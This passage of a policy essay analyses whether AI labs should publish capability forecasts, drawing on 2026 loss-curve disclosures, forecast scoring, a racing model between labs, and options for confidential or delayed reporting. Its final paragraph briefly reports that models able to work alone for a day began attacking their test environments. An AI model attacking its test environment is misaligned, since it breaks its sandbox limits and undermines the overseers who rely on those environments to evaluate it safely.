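The change of pace matters a great deal for planning. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and that a model at about 0.76 had already produced groundbreaking mathematics. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take roughly three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one, though the new trend is less than a year old and may not last.

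Outsiders could not have calculated this before November 22. They could test GPT-5.2 only after the later training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, so they could not tell how much of its skill came from each stage of training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. OpenAI also measured loss on its private code, which no outsider could have used.

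The data may have surprised some readers more than it should have. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that well-informed outsiders already knew that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, and that its president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this view, the jump is a one-time recovery. But even readers who knew this did not know how big the recovery was and had no figure for the unreleased model.

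There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI used a small set of test data and may not have fully adjusted for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no similar break. METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output.

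Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic responded "in kind" by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The two labs used different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

Kaplan also used OpenAI's figures to show that loss misses some gains in capability. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025.

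One voluntary disclosure led to a second and to a public argument about how to interpret both. This is a form of pooling, but it involved only two of the labs, and each chose which data to measure.

### Whether the forecasts would be candid

A lab might exaggerate its capability forecasts to attract investors and recruits, or understate them to avoid inviting regulation or alarming rivals.

Companies that forecast their own profits face similar temptations. Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken found in 2005 that managers biased their forecasts more heavily toward their own interests when investors would find the bias harder to detect. A profit forecast can eventually be checked against the company's audited accounts. An AI forecast, such as one that a model will be able to "assist a novice", is harder to check because there is no equivalent record to compare it with.

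Profit forecasts also affect beliefs about other companies. In 1987 Stephen Baginski found that when one company issued a forecast, the share prices of other companies in its industry tended to move in the same direction. A misleading forecast from one AI lab could therefore distort what investors believe about the other labs too.

Scoring old forecasts would give labs a reason to be honest. One common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and squares it, so lower scores are better. Suppose a lab believes its next model has a 60% chance of reaching a higher risk tier. If it says 60%, its expected score is

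0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

If the lab reports 20%, its expected score rises to 0.40. Reporting its true estimate gives the best expected score, so a lab that cares about its score should do that.

A single forecast reveals little, since an event with a 20% chance sometimes happens. If an honest lab made five separate forecasts of 20%, there would be about a 6% chance that three or more of the events occurred. With ten forecasts, the chance of six or more would be about 0.6%. Labs train few leading models in a year, so a regulator would need several forecasts about each one, covering different skills, to build a record quickly. The forecasts for one model would tend to be right or wrong together, so a useful record would take longer to build.

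A record of accurate forecasts would make a developer's later forecasts more credible. Patricia Williams found in 1996 that financial analysts responded more to a company's profit forecast when its previous one had been accurate.

Scoring requires forecasts that can turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's post said that an avalanche of pretraining advances could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, which nobody can score. A usable version would give, say, a 70% chance that OpenAI's best model will have a loss below 0.70 on the same data by July 1, 2027. Loss suits this purpose because an auditor could confirm the final number and because, according to Kaplan, labs can use it to predict a model's strength after pretraining.

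Labs would become vaguer again if a wrong forecast could lead to a fine. US securities law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and explains what could go wrong, and an AI rule could protect labs' forecasts in the same way. A lab could still improve its forecasting score by influencing the result, for example by testing a model less thoroughly so that it appears to stay in a lower tier. Outside testers would have to guard against that.

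### When labs know where they stand

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known model of a dangerous race between AI labs. Each lab has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a lab down, so the lab with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e measures the enmity between the labs. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

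Suppose two labs know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. The trailing lab can win only if its safety level is more than d below the leader's, so a win is worth at most s − d to it, where s is the leader's safety level. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The trailing lab has no reason to overtake as long as

s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, so s ≤ d/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it leads by 0.2 and e is 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the labs are level, both choose a safety level of 0 and disaster is certain. A known lead of e or more makes the race completely safe.

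Now suppose each lab knows only its own skill, which could be anywhere between 0 and m. Its best level of safety is then c/(1 + e). If the labs do not know even their own skill, both choose m/(2e), again up to 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster with two labs:

| What the labs know | e = 1, m = 1 | e = 1, m = 2 | e = 0.5, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 33% | 56% |
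| Both labs' skill | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information increases the danger, and in every column of the table the risk is lowest when labs know nobody's capability, including their own. A law can't bring about that ignorance, because labs already know their own test results. A disclosure rule would instead move them from the second row, where each lab knows only its own capability, to the third, where every lab's capability is public. That could raise or lower the risk, because disclosure makes close races more dangerous and uneven races safer. When the labs mind losing less (e = 0.5), the second effect is larger and publication lowers the risk.

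The result also depends on the assumption that the lab with the higher score always wins. Suppose instead that luck matters too, so a lab's chance of winning is 50% plus its lead in c − s, and that each lab cares only about its own safe win. Each extra point of safety then lowers a lab's chance of winning by one point, and its best choice is a safety level equal to that chance. Two labs that discover they are equally skilled choose a safety level of 0.5, rather than the 0 they would choose if the higher score always won. If one lab leads by 0.3 in skill, the chance of disaster is about 48% whether the labs know each other's skill or only their own (assuming they are equally far above and below the average). In such a race, publishing forecasts would barely affect safety.

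Real labs probably fall between these versions. Training runs have uncertain outcomes and customers can switch between companies, so a small lead rarely determines who wins. But if a lab believes that the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead for good, it will behave more as if the slightest lead did.

The evidence from November 2026 does not show a rival speeding up. Eight days after OpenAI published its data, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By METR's estimate,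 OpenAI's loss would fall by about 0.018 in six weeks, nearly as much as it used to fall in a year.

Amodei did not present the delay as a response to OpenAI's data, and Anthropic may have decided on it earlier. The company also had a strong unreleased model, so it may not have felt behind. A lab that did react by cutting safety tests would probably not announce it.

### When a public forecast crowds out private judgment

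A published forecast can also make its readers worse informed as a group. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 how this can happen when people want both to be right and to agree with one another. For example, an investor profits from guessing what other investors will do, and a forecaster may prefer making the same mistake as others to being the only one who is wrong.

Let k be the importance of agreeing with others, from 0 (none) to just below 1. Each person has private information with a precision of 1, meaning that its errors have a variance of 1. Everyone also sees a public forecast with precision a. Because people know that others have seen the public forecast too, they give it a weight of a/(a + 1 − k), more than its accuracy deserves. Their average squared error is

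[a + (1 − k)²] / (a + 1 − k)².

| Precision of the public forecast | Error if people only want to be right (k = 0) | Error if agreement matters a lot (k = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One eighth as precise as private information | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| Half as precise | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Equally precise | 0.50 | 0.68 |

When people are under strong pressure to agree, a poor public forecast raises the error by a third, and a public forecast helps only if it is more than half as precise as their own information. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the harmful case is unlikely in practice, because public forecasts are seldom that much worse than private information.

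Svensson's point is persuasive for outsiders, who know little about unreleased models, but weaker for rival labs. Their researchers have good private evidence about what their training methods can do and might set it aside to follow a competitor's curve. If every forecaster relied on OpenAI's loss figures, their errors would become correlated, and averaging their forecasts would improve accuracy less. Kaplan's reply reduced this danger by giving readers a second lab's data and a reason not to rely on loss alone.

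### Publish, report in confidence or wait

A regulator can limit the risk of a race by controlling who sees a forecast and when:

| Option | Who can prepare | What rivals learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Everyone | Where they stand now | May set off a race if the labs are close |
| Report only to government | Officials and those they warn | Nothing, unless it leaks | Other labs and independent experts cannot check or use the forecast |
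| Publish after a delay | Officials at once, everyone else later | Where they stood some months ago | The warning may come too late |

Confidential reporting is the oldest of these proposals for AI forecasts. Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* suggested that labs voluntarily send the UK government reports on their computing power and test results at least a month before training and again a month before release. A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports. Mulani and Whittlestone saw leaks to competitors as a serious risk. They also recommended giving labs assurances about how the government would use the reports, so that labs would not avoid tests that might reveal dangers.

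A government that can act on the reports could also hold rival labs to a shared safety standard, which the labs cannot do themselves. In the racing model, two evenly matched labs abandon safety because each expects the other to overtake it. If a regulator saw that they were evenly matched and required both to keep s at 0.8 or above, neither would lose ground by complying, and the chance of disaster would be at most 20%. Amodei's proposal to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety would work this way. If officials have no power to enforce such a rule, a confidential report gives them time to prepare but does not slow the race.

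Delayed publication works only if the delay is longer than the typical gap between labs and shorter than the forecast's horizon. If labs are about three months apart, the government could publish a one-year forecast after six months. By then, rivals would have caught up to where the leader was when it made the forecast, and hospitals and network operators would still have six months to prepare. But if OpenAI's models do reach the next range of loss within five or six months, a six-month delay would leave no time to prepare. Delay is therefore less useful when progress is faster, which is also when warnings matter most.

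Publishing only an average of the labs' forecasts would not hide much either. As with incident totals, each lab could subtract its own figure to work out the average of the others, and a slow lab would learn that it was well behind.

It would be better to disclose different parts of a forecast to different audiences. The date and the planned computing power do the most to intensify a race, and they are mainly useful to the government. Rival labs mostly need to know which dangers to expect at which level of ability, for example that models able to work alone for a day began attacking their test environments. A lab could publish that warning without revealing its schedule, and a competitor six months behind would have that time to prepare for the same problem.
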